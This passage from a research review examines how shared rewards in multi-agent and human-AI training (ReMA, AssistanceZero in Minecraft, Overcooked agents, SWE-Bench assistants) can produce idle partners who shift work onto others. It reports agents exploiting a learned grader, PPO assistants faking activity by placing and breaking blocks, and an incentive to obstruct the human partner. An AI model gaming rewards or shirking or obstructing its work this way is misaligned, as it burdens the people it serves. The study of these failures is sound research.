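| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Every part helps on every test, and the influence score matters at least as much as the division. The differences on AIME24 are small, since it has only 30 problems and a fall from 20.0% to 13.3% is only two problems. The ablation results also include only accuracy, so we can't tell from them which part kept the reasoner active.

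Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, having a separate model grade every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to the pair learning to exploit the grader. The successful version still rewards both roles based on the same final answer, so a shared reward doesn't always produce a lazy partner.

### Later attempts to assign credit

There is still little research on credit within teams of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 56 core methods, of which only 4 are multi-agent.

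*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a pair much like ReMA's, in which a thinker writes out some reasoning and a solver reads it and answers. Its method, CCPO, gives the thinker a difference reward, the pair's score minus the solver's score when it answers alone. The paper's MATH500 scores make the damage from a shared reward less clear-cut.

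| Base model | Untrained pair | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

Training on a shared reward improved all four pairs. It produced more than three quarters of CCPO's gain in three of them, but less than a third in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair. Pairs trained with CCPO scored between 1 and 2.2 points higher than those trained on the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run. The shared reward did better on some other tests. On AMC23, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair scored 57.5 with the shared reward and 45.0 with CCPO.

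Li and colleagues also removed the thinker after CCPO training, which lowered the scores of the three pairs they tested by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, so the thinkers were contributing a little. There is no matching test for thinkers trained on a shared reward, so it is unclear whether CCPO made them contribute more. In theory, CCPO mainly reduces noise, because the solver's solo score, like COMA's baseline, doesn't change the average direction of learning.

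With a shared reward, each agent's training signal includes the effects of its teammates' good and bad luck, and this noise matters more in larger teams. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), crediting agents for their own contributions brought no training gain in teams of three, but in teams of nine, agents with individual credit did better than agents with a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. A pair of one person and one assistant is smaller than either of these teams, so better credit assignment may not help it much.

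Other methods define a contribution differently. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) estimates a worker's credit by masking its part of the work, and bases the planner's credit on the average for its workers. A planner that did everything itself would gain little from this score. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores parts of a message separately, so new information and repetition can earn different credit. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit in written language instead of numbers.

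### Teams that learned to contribute without individual credit

The strongest evidence against a general rule that shared rewards breed idleness comes from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*. They gave each of four copies of a small language model a secret number. The team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order, and every member received the same reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team used}}{\text{tokens the team was allowed}}\right).$$

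$S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes. Writing therefore incurs a penalty, but all four members share it.

Early in training, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled into a pattern where each member broadcast once, and the success rate reached 93%. When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each member only for submitting a correct list itself, the success rate was 13%, as members learned to read other people's numbers before sending their own and many stopped sending.

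Under the team reward, a member that wrote nothing could reduce the team's penalty by at most 0.0625 points, a quarter of the maximum, but without that member's number the team would almost certainly fail and earn 0. In ReMA, the planner could solve many problems alone, so the pair often lost no reward when the reasoner was silent. The important difference is whether the team can succeed without the idle member, as in the maintenance systems where one working part was enough.

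Jha and colleagues also tested a task that any member could complete alone, finding the exit from a tree of rooms. On this task, individual and shared rewards worked about equally well. Both experiments used small models and one training run per condition.

Sending a number didn't help the sender complete its own list, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to help others under a group reward when it learns not to under a private one. It doesn't show that the model will sacrifice its own reward, because under a group reward the sender's score rises too. A direct test would switch a model trained on a group reward to a private one and see whether it still helped when doing so lowered its reward. Some observers suspect that group rewards explain a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents gave up their own evaluation scores to help others, but the evidence is circumstantial.

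In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained whole organisations, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same advantage, a simple scheme that Zarov and colleagues conclude is enough. Average scores on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training.

The scheme included two safeguards against idleness. It penalised organisations for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed. In several tasks where agents could lose points, it also left out of training any attempt that earned exactly zero, since doing nothing would otherwise look better than trying and losing. Neither measure checked whether a specialist did useful work after being hired.

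### A partner with the same weights

Sharing one network between two agents solved the lazy-agent problem in one-corridor Fetch. ReMA's roles also share a network, yet one of them still went idle. This is possible because the roles have different instructions, so the network can learn to contribute a lot as the planner and little as the reasoner.

Separate networks might behave differently. Wan and colleagues found that a shared network learned faster than separate ones on a small set of problems. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), however, a shared network reached most of its gain in 136 steps instead of 281 after a change in how much each role counted in training, so the balance between roles can matter even when they all receive the same final reward.

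Training improved ReMA's planner while the reasoner contributed less, because every update changed the network behind both roles. The balance would change differently with a human partner, who doesn't improve with the assistant's training updates and may get tired or stop cooperating if the assistant keeps sending blank messages.

No person took part in any of these mathematics experiments. The closest parallel to working with a person is that ReMA's reasoner received the planner's messages where a user's messages would normally appear, so it learned to send blanks to something in the user's position. But those messages often contained most of the solution, whereas a person usually writes to an assistant because they don't have a solution. An assistant that replied to a bare question with a blank would normally fail the task and lose the reward, unless the person gave up waiting and solved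 the problem themselves.

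## A Minecraft building assistant that learned to do nothing

In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal, so even a capable assistant may have nothing useful to do at first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game for a human and a robot who share the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ is what the human wants. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from what the human does.

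The human has a reason to teach the robot $\theta$, because the robot earns more reward for both of them once it knows $\theta$. In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. The human's best turn on its own is to make two staples, worth 1.02, but a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 points on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. Over both turns, the human does best by making one of each whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds for $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

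Teaching can also require the human to take a detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. The robot later did better on its own if the person had acted as a teacher and visited both good areas than if they had acted as an expert, going straight to the best spot and staying there. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the human also teaches in the solutions to larger games.

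The best joint strategy can therefore have the human do more work early on, and how much more depends on whether the reward accounts for the human's effort.

### A house that only the human can see

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than $10^{400}$, based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The human sees a blueprint of the goal house, while the assistant sees only the world and what the human does in it.

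The reward depends on the distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that the players would still have to place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the goal house $\theta$. If a step changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, both players receive

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta).$$

Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each misplaced one, whoever placed it. (The paper prints these two terms of the reward the other way round, which would penalize correct blocks.) The reward does not penalize effort. A game ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

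To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of a human builder, so they recorded 18 building sessions with five people and trained a network to imitate them. Working alone, this model placed or broke 200 blocks per game and completed 70.8% of the house.

### What the standard algorithm learned

They first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it in 1,000 games with new houses. Each of the three PPO rows after the first adds one change to the row above.

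| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | Human model's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 200 |
| PPO with shared reward | 71.6% | 0.0% | 203 |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 2.2% | 200 |
| Reward only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 3.5% | 200 |
| Extra training on block types | 74.1% | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 27.0% | 158 |

The first PPO assistant built none of the house. The human model took 203 actions with the assistant and 200 alone, a difference within the margin of error, so the assistant saved it no work but didn't clearly add any. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, so the problem wasn't a lack of building skill.

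Some PPO assistants only walked around or stood still. Others kept placing and breaking the same block, which would have looked like work in a count of the assistant's actions but earns nothing overall, because each point gained is lost at the next step.

If a block has a probability $p$ of being correct and gaining a point, and otherwise loses a point, it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is positive only if the assistant is more than 50% sure. An untrained assistant choosing among thousands of possible placements is nearly always wrong, so it does better by placing no blocks and scoring zero.

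The shared reward makes this harder to unlearn. PPO judges an action partly by the points that follow it, and in this experiment a point lost 20 steps later still counted as 0.36 of a point. PPO could therefore penalize the assistant for a well-placed block because the human model made mistakes soon afterward. Laidlaw and colleagues think the clearest signal in the noise early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant settled on building almost nothing before it had learned to build well.

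### Paying the assistant for its own blocks

One way to reduce the noise is to ignore the human model's blocks and reward the assistant only for its own. In the table, this raised the assistant's share of the house from 2.2% to 3.5% but did not reduce the human model's work. The increase may be due to chance, because a separate ablation, apparently with the same settings, gives 0.0%.

Assistants that also had extra training on block types give a better comparison. The ordinary reward gave 0 points for placing the wrong type of block where the house needed a block, so the assistant got no signal that the position was right. The extra training pushed it towards the correct type. With this training, the assistant built 7.2% of the house when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded only its own blocks, and 0.3% when they kept the shared reward. The human model took 191 actions in the first case and 200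 in the second. The shared reward therefore seems to have been part of the problem, although the assistant wasn't much help even without it.

One variant of the assistant, also rewarded only for its own blocks, scored −14.4%, meaning that it damaged more than it built. The pair completed only 62.4% of the house, and the human model would have been better off with an idle partner.

Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that this reward could be unsafe because "the assistant may be incentivized to prevent the human from taking actions". A house needs a limited number of blocks, so each one the human places is a point the assistant can no longer earn. Suppose the assistant stops the human from placing five correct blocks and places three of them itself. It earns 3 points, although the team is 2 points worse off. A difference reward would give it −2. None of the assistants in the experiment reportedly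 obstructed the human, and most hardly built anything. The incentive would matter more for an assistant good enough to build the house.

### Predicting the house before building it

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, was trained on the full shared reward again. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. This kind of search requires knowing each move's result and reward. In the building game, both depend on the hidden house, which determines the points and the human's next action.

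AssistanceZero therefore uses one network with four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of future reward
- a probability for each block type at each position in the goal house
- a prediction of the human's next action

The search uses the last two to simulate the result of placing a particular block. If the network gives an empty position an 80% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 20% chance of staying empty, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 30% stone and 70% empty, placing stone would lose 0.4 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

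The training program knows the real house and uses it to correct AssistanceZero's predictions. Even an assistant that stands still for a whole game gets this feedback, so it can learn how people's houses tend to look. A PPO assistant that had stopped building got very little information about which blocks would have been right. This difference is probably the main reason AssistanceZero didn't end up doing nothing.

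Laidlaw and colleagues added a similar prediction task to PPO, without the search, and none of those assistants built more than 2.8% of the house, so prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough. Memory also mattered. Without it, AssistanceZero scored −0.6%, presumably because it couldn't keep track of what the human had been doing.

With AssistanceZero, the human model's actions fell from 200 to 158 while the completed share of the house rose by 9 percentage points. The assistant built 27% of the house, so roughly 9 points of its work were additional and the other 18 replaced work the human model used to do. The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search during testing, so its advantage came from better training and didn't require extra computing time during the game.

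### Building with real people

Before testing the assistant on people, Laidlaw and colleagues retrained it with a stronger human model that combined imitation with planning. This model completed 90.0% of the house in 245 actions when working alone, and 92.6% in 179 actions with the new assistant. The difference in completion is within the margin of error, so nearly all of the benefit in this test was the reduction in the human model's work.

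They also trained two assistants without a shared reward. One predicted what a person would build next, as autocomplete tools do for code, and the other learned to imitate an expert human assistant. These assistants also did little, building 2.3% and 2.9% of the house and saving the human model only four or five actions.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. Because people get faster as they learn a house, Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions. They didn't tell participants which assistant was which.

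Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The block count doesn't include the work of walking around and watching the assistant.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls one block too high, the participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. The assistant had made work for the participant, but a single action was enough to teach it the right height. In another case, it watched a participant mark out the foundation and then helped dig it.

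### Why the human had less to do

It may seem odd that the human's work fell when the reward never counted it. In fact, the reward could easily have been indifferent. When we add up the rewards over a whole game, all the distances in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[d(s_t, \theta) - d(s_{t+1}, \theta)\bigr] = d(s_1, \theta) - d(s_{T+1}, \theta).$$

The total depends only on how far the world was from the goal at the start and at the end. If the human always finishes the house, the final distance is 0 and the total is the same whatever the assistant does. Take a house that needs 100 blocks:

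| What the assistant does | Human's actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Places 50 correct blocks | 50 | 100 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Places 50 blocks where none belong | 150 | 100 |

In the last row, the assistant loses 50 points, but the human earns them back by clearing up the mess. The human does three times as much work as in the first row, for the same total reward.

Two features of the experiment broke this tie. The first human model left 29% of the house unfinished, so correct blocks from the assistant could raise the final total. The training also discounted later rewards by 5% per step, so a correct block earns 1 point now but about 0.6 if the human places it ten steps later. The assistant therefore earned more reward if the house was built sooner, and each correct block it placed left one fewer for the human.

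Speed probably mattered more than the time limit for most decisions. With this discount, a point 100 steps away is worth less than 0.01, so the end of a 1,500-step game has almost no influence on the assistant's early actions. That suggests the assistant would still have a reason to build beside a human who could finish in time. But the discount rewards fast progress and doesn't penalize human effort, so the human won't necessarily do less.

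Laidlaw and colleagues have some evidence on this, because two of their human models, trained to maximize reward with PPO and AlphaZero respectively, could finish nearly every house alone. Both models played with the same kind of partner, a set of eight assistants trained using AssistanceZero, and each assistant had trained with a different human model.

| Human model | Actions alone | With the assistant trained beside it | Range over all eight assistants |
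|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 401–537 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 346 | 316–462 |

With every assistant, the AlphaZero model did less work and the PPO model did more. In the worst case, the PPO model did 38% more work and the house was no more complete. A trained assistant can therefore create more work for a partner who didn't need help. But the PPO model had learned to build alone, so another player's blocks may simply have disrupted its building. Both models also built far faster than people do.

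The study with people is more reassuring, because participants could finish their houses alone but still placed and broke fewer blocks with AssistanceZero. However, AssistanceZero's training partner hadn't always finished, so the study doesn't show what an assistant would learn from training with a fully capable human. A direct test would use a human model that always finishes and compare three assistants: one trained with the discount, one without it, and one with a penalty for each human action.

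### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a chat assistant this way. Messages would be the actions, a written task would be the hidden goal, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, but their outline includes no penalty for the user's effort in answering them.

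This kind of training has begun. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a simulated user a goal from a real conversation and has the assistant's responses rated by judges who know that goal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models with both patient and impatient simulated users. An impatient user discourages questions indirectly, because the assistant may run out of chances to ask. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the model explicit numerical penalties and trains it to choose between guessing, hedging and asking.

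Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a prototype coding assistant that learns from real users. The language model that writes the code stays fixed, while a smaller model learns when and how to step in, based on which lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes. This method treats a deletion as information about what the user wants, which is different from penalizing the assistant for the user's effort in deleting.

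Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, subtract the user's effort from the shared reward:

$$R = G - C.$$

$G$ is the value of the result to the user, and $C$ is the effort the interaction takes, including reading questions, writing answers and dealing with a wrong action. The paper's assistant needs no additional training. Before asking a question, it simulates possible answers and estimates whether the improvement in the result would outweigh the user's effort. In household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct its answers afterwards, it often found that asking first wasn't worth the effort.

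Training can also make an assistant do too much. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods often push agents to finish tasks by themselves, including the parts where the user should decide. For example, a programmer may accept a long block of code and then have to find and fix a wrong assumption in it. The researchers instead train a coding assistant to write only the predictable part. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of a human-written program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. It then leaves the next choice to the programmer.

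In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Judged only by the number of suggestions, it would seem to do less work than the alternative, even though it left users less code to clean up.

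## Overcooked: team scores that hide who did the work

Laidlaw and colleagues counted the human's actions in Minecraft, so they could tell when an assistant saved the human work. Studies of AI partners more often report only the team's score, and many of them use Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified two-player version for research. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both players get 20 points for each soup served, whoever made it, and lose none for walking or carrying.

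An idle cook hurts the score more in some kitchens than in others. In Forced Coordination, each player can reach only some of the equipment, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either player can do the whole job by walking around a central counter, although passing onions across it is quicker. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person alone could score roughly 180 points there, or nine soups, in a game of about 1,200 steps.

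Some agents trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. Others practised with a human model, which imitated recordings of people. To speed up learning, all the agents also received small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and these rewards shrank to zero during training. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than those trained only with other agents.

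Carroll and colleagues also described what the agents did, but didn't count how often they did it. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting beside it while the person filled the other. In another, they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. Even training with the human model produced one agent that "lets the human model do most of the hard work". Carroll and colleagues attributed this to poor training in that position, which would mean the agent never learned its part.

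### Counting useful hand-overs

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, wanted to measure how much partners rely on each other. They describe every action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true, a method from automated planning. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier one makes true something that the later one needs:

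$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Here $a_j^{t}$ is player $j$'s action at step $t$, and $\text{add}$ is the set of facts that action makes true. Player $i$ acts $k$ steps later, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts that must already be true for player $i$'s action to be possible. For example, if a person puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and the agent can then pick the onion up.

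An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up in something the team delivers, and the exchange can't be a loop, meaning that the giver must not get the object back in the same state and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. So two cooks who pass one onion back and forth gain nothing. In Overcooked, the total is in effect the number of useful hand-overs. A program calculates it by replaying the game and checking each action against a list of what the partner's earlier actions made true.

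Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, called FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. All four methods first use self-play to produce a varied population of partners, then train a new agent with them to maximize the team's score. The methods differ mainly in how they vary the partners. FCP comes from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), where both players also receive the same reward for each delivery.

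The 36 human participants were university students, five of whom took part in a pilot. Each played 16 rounds with different trained partners. The table gives average results. Hand-overs per soup are calculated from the other figures, assuming a soup is worth 20 points, as in the original game.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful hand-overs | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Useful hand-overs | Per soup |
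|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

In Forced Coordination, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81. A high correlation is expected there because the layout seems to require about four hand-overs per soup, presumably three onions and a dish. In Counter Circuit, where hand-overs are optional, the correlation was only 0.19. When agents played Counter Circuit with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 useful hand-overs and HSP 1.8.

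In Counter Circuit, the agents also left most of what people put on the counter. Between 70% and 98% of the hand-overs that people started there failed, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Some of these may not have been offers, because a person might put an onion down just to free their hands.

A test with a scripted partner removes that doubt, because the script's job was to pass onions across the counter. COLE failed to take up 89% of the script's offers and scored 36, while MEP failed to take up 76% and scored 43. HSP and FCP took up none and scored 0. The score exposed the problem in this test because the script didn't step in and cook. A person probably would have, and Biswas and colleagues warn that people may make up for an idle agent and keep the team's score high. Their results show little reliance between partners, but without a measure of how much work each partner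 did, they don't show whether the people worked harder.

Asking the participants would not have settled who did the work. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5, significantly above neutral, to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to cooperate. People may count an agent as responsive if it stays out of their way.

### Does the shared score cause this?

Biswas and colleagues also retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence:

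$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{teaming}}.$$

Hand-overs rose steadily with the bonus and hardly changed without it, while the task score stayed about the same. Since the reward was the only difference, this is good evidence that the ordinary shared score gives agents little reason to learn hand-overs. Biswas and colleagues explain that agents in a kitchen like Counter Circuit settle on working separately before exploring working together. These were preliminary experiments, and the published comparison covers the agents' training, not games with people.

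An agent could earn the bonus without saving its human partner any work, by leaving onions on the counter for the partner to carry the rest of the way.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) selects kitchen layouts in which high scores depend on cooperation, and *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of the game that requires it. An idle agent would lower the score in these kitchens, but experiments in them can't show what an agent does when its partner could manage alone. In *DuoCook* (2026), a newer cooking benchmark, one model controls both players under a shared score, so there is no separate partner to take on extra work.

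### Four pairs with the same score

Suppose four pairs each deliver nine soups in Counter Circuit and score 180 points. A cook working alone needs nine interactions with the kitchen to make and serve one soup. Picking up three onions and putting them in the pot takes six, and fetching a dish, filling it and serving it takes three.

| Division of labour | Score | Human's interactions | Agent's interactions | Useful hand-overs |
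|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes every soup | 180 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Human makes four soups, agent makes five | 180 | 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Human passes onions, agent does the rest | 180 | 54 | 81 | 27 |
| Agent makes every soup | 180 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

If training turned an agent that made five soups into one that made none, the human's interactions would rise from 36 to 81. This effort shifting would not change the score or the number of hand-overs. Constructive interdependence is nonzero only for the pair that passes onions. It is 0 for the other three pairs, whether the human does everything or nothing.

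More hand-overs don't guarantee less human work either. The person who passes onions has 54 interactions, while the person who makes four soups alone has 36. However, passing saves walking, which the table doesn't include.

### When the agent leaves nothing to do

In the last row, the agent does all the work, which people don't always welcome. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, studied a similar case, with an agent that could do most of the cooking itself. They analysed games from 23 people who each played 20 rounds with it in a small kitchen. Team scores didn't change significantly, but people made a growing share of the deliveries.

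The agent stayed the same throughout, so the trend came from changes in what people did, not from the agent's training. It isn't clear that people did more work overall. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that they preferred delivering soup to putting onions in the pot, and a count of deliveries would not include onions that the agent carried instead.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 287 people which partners they preferred in a different game, where a person and an agent catch moving targets for points. Each person played three-minute rounds with two of five agents and chose the one they liked better. They did this once with up to 5 targets on screen and once with up to 15. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the results don't show the effects of training.

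| Agent | Rule | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best catches regardless of the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits to match the person's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but takes the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

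The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself and left its human partners with the fewest. Being considerate lowered team scores little, if at all. With few targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored highest, closely followed by the Omit agent's. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own. Neither score alone predicted the choice. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. That can't be the whole explanation, because people chose the Delay agent, which was meant to narrow the score gap, only about half the time. When targets were scarce, people also disliked an agent that took targets they were already chasing. The screen displayed both scores, which may have encouraged people to compare them.

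Team scores predicted people's opinions only weakly across a larger range of agents too. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two AI partners each. The correlation between the team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 without the partner that played at random.

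### Letting people choose their share

An agent can let a person decide how much to do instead of guessing. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained Overcooked agents that received the shared reward of 1 point per soup plus private rewards or penalties for particular jobs. The private amounts varied at random during training, and the agents could observe them, so they learned a different way of playing for each setting. People could then encourage an agent to deliver soup or put onions in the pot, or discourage it from doing so.

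The "discourage" setting is a penalty of 1 point. An agent with that penalty on deliveries gains nothing overall from delivering a soup itself, but gains 1 point if the human delivers it. The agent therefore has a motive to free-ride on deliveries, though here the person has asked for this behavior.

In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with a partner they could control, three with one whose fixed settings they could see, and three with one whose settings were hidden. They then chose a partner for a final round, usually the controllable one.

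When team scores were equal, people rated a partner whose settings they could change about 1.4 points more enjoyable and 1.6 points more effective, on a 21-point scale, than one whose settings were hidden. An extra soup raised each rating by about 1.2 points, so control had a slightly larger effect than one extra soup. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made no significant difference to either rating.

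In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner. It also means some people kept a job for themselves without improving the score. These were short games, though, and someone who enjoys a task in a game may still be happy to hand over their expense reports.

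### What to record besides the score

To detect effort shifting in Overcooked, researchers would need to record everything each player does, including walking and waiting. If they recorded only interactions, they would miss the extra steps a person takes to get around an agent that doesn't move aside. They would also need to count each job separately, so that a person who delivers more soup but carries fewer onions doesn't appear to be doing more work overall. And they would need to know who chose the division of labour, because work that a person asked to keep doesn't indicate a fault in training.

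Such a test could start with Biswas and colleagues' two rewards. Researchers could add a third version that subtracts a small amount for each step the human takes. They could then compare how many steps people take in Counter Circuit to deliver the same number of soups with an agent trained on each reward and with an untrained agent.

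## Software agents trained with simulated users

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one language model with simulated users on several rewards, some of which penalized the agent for the effort it required of the user, and compared the results. This is the most direct test of whether an agent rewarded only for success learns to leave work to its user.

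The tasks come from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A full report averages 194 words. Sun and colleagues had a language model shrink each one to a vague request of about 11 words, which is all the agent sees at first. Another model plays the user and sees the full report. The agent can search the code or ask the user a question, and it finishes by listing the functions that need changing. Its task score is

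$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2c}{n + m},$$

where $n$ is the number of functions it lists, $m$ is the number that really needed changing, and $c$ is the number on both lists. An agent that lists six functions, including three of the four right ones, scores 60.

The user knows things the agent needs. Agents that couldn't ask scored 44.11 on vague requests and 64.50 on full reports, so some questions are a sensible use of the user's time. In one session, the request was about a confusing error message that appeared when someone removed a column from a table. After many failed attempts to reproduce the error, the agent asked which steps had led to the message, received them, and fixed the bug.

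### Putting a price on an answer

The simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, also grades each question by how much effort it takes to answer. A question is low-effort if the full report contains the answer, medium-effort if the report doesn't and the user replies "I don't know" after some thought, and high-effort if the user would have to find out, for example by reading documentation or debugging the code.

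The full reward has three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}.$$

The effort term adds 0.05 if every question was easy, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium question and 0.5 for each hard one. The preference term covers how the user likes to be asked, such as one question at a time or only at the start. It adds 0.05 if the agent follows the preference and subtracts varying amounts if it doesn't.

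Suppose an agent would score 0.4 out of 1 on a task without help. Asking the user for the error message (an easy question) would raise the score to 0.6, and asking them to trace the bug through the code (a hard one) would raise it to 0.8. These task scores are invented, but the penalties are the real ones.

| What the agent asks | Task reward only | Task and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.40 |
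| The easy question | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| The hard question | 0.8 | 0.30 |

To maximize the task reward alone, the agent should send the user off to debug. When the reward also includes a penalty for user effort, asking a hard question increases the total only if it raises the task score by more than half of the maximum. Medium questions never increase the total, because by definition the user has no answer to them. Easy questions carry no penalty, however many the agent asks.

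The penalty is also limited, because the published learning rule counts any total below 0 as 0. If an attempt earns 0.3 for the task and includes one hard question, a second hard question does not reduce its reward any further.

Sun and colleagues tested the agents with a stricter measure. A session counts as low-effort only if its most demanding question was easy. If the agent answers a vague request wrongly without having asked anything, the session counts as high-effort, because the user has to find and fix the mistake. Without this rule, an agent could get a perfect effort score by always guessing instead of asking. The drawback is that a low score doesn't show whether the agent asked burdensome questions or guessed wrong.

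### What the effort penalty changed

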